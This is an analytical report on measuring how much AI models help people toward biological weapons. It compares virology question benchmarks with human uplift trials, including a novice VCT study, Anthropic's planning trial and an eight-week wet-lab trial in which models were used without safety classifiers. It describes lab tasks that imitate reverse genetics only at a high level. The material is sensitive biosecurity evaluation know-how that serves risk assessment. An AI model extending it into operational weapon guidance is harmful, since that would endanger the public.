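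The argument against treating high scores as evidence of uplift is that the test has no human participants, and expert-level answers have often appeared without measurable uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), between 19% and 69% of ratings were expert-level, depending on whether the weapons were biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear. Only radiological weapons met both of the study's criteria for uplift, and biology showed no material uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists VCT scores of about 30% for a model released in 2024, 38% for one from 2025 and 52% for one from 2026. Over the same period, its estimates of uplift across the whole path to a weapon stayed low and did not rise steadily.

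*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also reports that uplift at the first stage, choosing an idea, is now large and close to its maximum, because models have saturated OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats. The scores don't establish this. Saturation shows that *m* is near 100%, but the uplift could still be small if people could look up most of the answers. The same mistake is possible with any question set without a human baseline.

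Ho and Berg conclude, more cautiously, that a poor score is good evidence of little added risk while a good score is highly ambiguous. For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model would give novices real help. Suppose also that 95% of models that would help novices beat the virologists on VCT, and so do 60% of models that would not. A score above the virologists' raises the developer's estimate only from 20% to 28%. A score below theirs, provided it doesn't come from refusals, lowers it to 3%. The percentages are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever most unhelpful models would also pass. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise accepts that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

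A test score that can't demonstrate uplift can still justify a precaution. In 2025, Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models enabled amateurs to build biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests no longer ruled out the danger. But a test that nearly every leading model passes can no longer rule out the danger for any of them. In the example, if 95% of unhelpful models also beat the virologists, passing would leave the developer's estimate unchanged at 20%.

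## What trials with people add to question scores

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers give two groups of volunteers the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. If the researchers assign people at random, any other differences between the groups should be due to chance, so the difference in their success rates estimates what the model adds.

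An evaluator who infers uplift from a question score has to guess how often a person would succeed without the model, how often they would accept its answers and whether they could act on them. A trial's results reflect all three. The group that uses only the internet matters most, and Anthropic argues that evaluators should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which is the internet. Evaluators can run a question set on every new model, but trials are too slow and expensive for that.

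### Novices answering VCT questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came closest to testing directly whether search-resistant questions can distinguish help from AI from help from the web. The team, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and several other sets. Ten people answered the written questions. Most had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, and some had experience of testing language models. They alternated, question by question, between web search without AI summaries and web search plus a choice of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could spend up to 90 minutes on a VCT question, whereas the searchers who tested GPQA took about half an hour per question.

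The table shows their scores on VCT and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT). The VCT score for a model alone is SecureBio's published score for o3 on the whole test.

| Who answered | VCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the web | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Specialists with the web | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with the web and AI models | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| AI models alone | 43.8% (o3) | 41.1% (average of several models) |

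The 5.1% is the baseline for novices with web access that SecureBio's announcement of VCT lacked. It shows that people without biology training rarely find the answers, even with 90 minutes and a browser. It is weaker evidence about biologists from neighbouring fields, whom SecureBio had in mind when it told writers how obscure the answers should be. The novices may also not have tried very hard. Most were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop once they felt they were making no progress, whereas GPQA's searchers were offered large bonuses.

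Access to models raised the novices' VCT score by 22.6 points. Two people attempted each of 60 VCT questions. If one of them had models and the other did not, novices with models got about 17 questions right and those with only the web got about three. With 60 answers in each group, the 95% interval for the gain is about 10 to 35 points. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied all the answers, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. VCT's exact-match scoring does not explain it either. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements each answer would have to add or drop to match the key, and the answers from novices with models were closer at every checkpoint.

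The novices' lead over the specialists is much less certain. On VCT it is 5.5 points, about one standard error if there were 60 answers. The specialists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though they answered questions in their own fields. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory methods, the specialists scored higher, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

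The novices did not get the full benefit of the models. The uplift formula *a*(*m* − *w*) gives a rough estimate of *a*, how often they accepted a model's answer, from the model's score *m* and the web-only score *w*. The novices' gain implies that *a* was about 58% if *m* is o3's 43.8%, and about 70% if *m* is the 37.6% that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used most, scored alone. Both estimates assume that the 60 questions were as hard as the rest of VCT. A question score would therefore have overstated these users' uplift by roughly half, but it would have given the right direction and rough size.

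Refusals probably did not hold the novices back, since the notes of 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. They seem to have had more trouble telling good answers from bad. About half expressed doubt about which of several models to believe, and when participants with models said they were 100% confident, they averaged only about 45%.

The paper's headline result, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds. Accuracy across all the tests rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high.

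How much a model helps may depend on whether users can find the source without it. On Long-Form Virology, a design task in several parts, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that the task was based on. The web-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, so the models added no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to participants having the paper, since they had to read the source rather than search for it. The comparison had about 15 participants and could have missed a modest gain, but the result fits the idea that much of a model's advantage comes from finding and combining information in ways a novice cannot.

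Humanity's Last Exam is the only written set on which novices with models clearly beat the best model alone, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that interacting with a model is especially valuable on such questions. But a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early. The novices could also use the web, while the models alone had to answer immediately. The study used 18 of the exam's questions, so 27.8% is five correct answers, and one lucky answer moves the score by more than 5 points.

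Studies like this one make a test less secret. The participants agreed not to share the questions, but most of those who had access to models asked the models for direct answers, so the wording of some private questions reached Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants who searched the web presumably also sent fragments of questions to search engines.

### Plans on paper

In other trials, participants write a plan. The early ones, by OpenAI and RAND, found no statistically significant gain and are now mainly of historical interest. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, participants used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 to complete written tasks covering five stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it. GPT-4 brought only "mild uplifts" in accuracy and completeness.

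In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a bioweapons acquisition trial that gave participants up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic hired 8 to 10 people per group through two contracting firms, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, listed no human uplift trial for the six other developers it reviewed. Its list may be incomplete, since Ho and Berg mention an earlier text-based trial of Meta's Llama 3.

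Zhang and colleagues call the result notable uplift and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards. It is hard to judge how notable the uplift is because, as Ho and Berg complained, the rubric used to give the internet-only group its 25% score is private, and the threshold of five times that score is 125%, which is impossible to reach.

The baseline can make a threshold impossible to reach, and it also affects how dangerous a model appears. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible ratio of aided to unaided scores is one divided by the baseline. A group that scores 25% unaided can improve at most fourfold, while a group that scores 10% can improve tenfold. A stricter rubric or less capable recruits would lower the baseline and make the same model look more dangerous.

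Small groups also make the ratio unstable. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the internet-only group has nine people. Its average would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, so a measured 25% could reflect a true baseline anywhere from 12% to 38%. If people with the model scored 60%, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5 times. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk is at the edge of what such a trial could distinguish. The difference between the groups' scores is more stable, but with nine people in each group, it would have to be about 26 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

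Graders score written plans that nobody carries out, so a plan that would fail at the first practical difficulty can score well if it covers the right steps. Models may also have an advantage in these tests that has little to do with danger. Zhang and colleagues found that participants with models wrote about 38 words more per answer, and a rubric that rewards coverage may reward length. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that it was not sure how uplift in its evaluations translates into real-world uplift. It used a probabilistic model to estimate this, and had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

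Later trials do not always have an internet-only group. Reflection's trial of Beam, for example, compared it with another open-weight model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hands-on trials are rarer. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared employees who had an AI reasoning model with a group that had only the internet. The largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

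The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to the internet-only group and 77 to the group with models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues set the goals but supplied no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could repeat a task as often as they liked.

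The internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia, scientific databases, textbooks and online courses. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email, messaging, chatrooms and all known AI tools, including the summaries on search pages. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues chose these companies' models partly for their VCT scores. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models.

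The main outcome, set in advance, was completing all three of the middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the success rates for each task, calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
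| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so no single task shows a clear effect. Cell culture comes closest to showing one. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes it weaker evidence of an effect.

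Because so few people had finished, the researchers then ran an unplanned analysis. They pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical reverse genetics task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the true effect is positive was about 85%. This is a prediction for a task nobody in the trial attempted, and it depends on the five tasks being a fair sample of such work.

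A 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent steps would multiply to about 2.7-fold over the sequence. The pooled estimate for the three middle tasks was much lower, at 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI had no visible effect on assembling DNA, which more than four-fifths of both groups failed to do. The same people also tended to succeed at several tasks. Of the nine people in the internet-only group who produced the virus, at least five had also assembled the DNA, compared with only 18% of the whole group. Success in a sequence therefore depends partly on who attempts it, and a calculation that treats the steps as independent will miss that.

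The results for partial progress were more consistent. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. People with models also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner. Models seem to have helped people start and get further, but had no measurable effect on how many finished in eight weeks.

### Why question scores and trial results diverge

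The two 2026 trials used nearly the same models. Access to them multiplied novices' VCT scores by five in Zhang and colleagues' study, but did not raise the number of people who completed the work in the laboratory trial. The age of the models cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the tasks, the users or the size of the trials.

The most obvious reason is that only nine of the 153 people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to finish, and 40.4% of the group with models. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than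 three times as many as this one had.

The laboratory result is therefore compatible with a real gain in knowledge. If models raise a novice's chance of knowing what to do by 23 points, as on VCT, but only one novice in ten has the manual skill to do it, the share who finish the work would rise by about 2 points. The trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, so it could not have distinguished such a gain from no gain.

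Practical skill is the usual explanation for such a gap, but it does not fit the pattern across the tasks well. The participants' behaviour gives it some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and models helped most clearly on that task. Assembling DNA depended more on information that can be written down, since participants had to pick the right fragments and reagents, but the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner but did not get them right sooner.

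VCT does not test that kind of sequence work much, so a high VCT score was a poor predictor of success at it. In a computer task from ABC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' participants did design DNA fragments well, scoring 78% with models and 17% without them. But they had programming experience, which most of the laboratory's novices may have lacked, and they did not have to make their designs work in a tube.

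Novices may also get less out of a model than an evaluator does. A virologist has already chosen the relevant details in a VCT question, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could paste the question into a model. Participants in the laboratory trial had to notice a problem, decide what mattered about it and recognise a wrong answer. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells might have been the most useful input. Their confidence in the models also fell over the eight weeks, while the internet-only group grew more convinced that models would have helped.

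Heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap, because neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. Better use might still have helped, since a long conversation can be a sign of being stuck. Researchers could test this by giving a third group several weeks of training with the models, or an expert who helps only with writing prompts. If that group did much better, the trial understated what a more practised user could achieve with the models.

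Time limits could bias a trial in either direction. Half of the group with models had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, and half of the internet-only group by about day 45. Participants could not try to produce the virus until they had succeeded at cell culture, so the median person without a model had less than two weeks left for it. A longer trial might have let the group with models turn its head start into more completed sequences, or let the internet-only group catch up. Ho and Berg add that someone pursuing a weapon may have more time and determination than a paid volunteer, in which case a trial's success rates would understate that person's chances.

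They also point out that a trial can overstate uplift if it supplies the equipment an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. Both groups received the same help, so it does not favour the models, but the trial does not measure how much a model could help someone find a laboratory and buy supplies unnoticed. Anthropic's planning trial covers some of that stage, though only on paper.

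Both trials tested models from 2025, and some participants had the newest ones for only part of the time. GPT-5 became available in the laboratory trial about two weeks before it ended. Newer models have since scored higher on VCT, and Hong and colleagues expect tools trained on genetic data to make fewer of the sequence errors that held their participants back. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. An evaluator estimating what a 2026 model adds can use their trial to judge how far laboratory results fall short of question scores, but that gap may have changed as models improved and people grew used to them.
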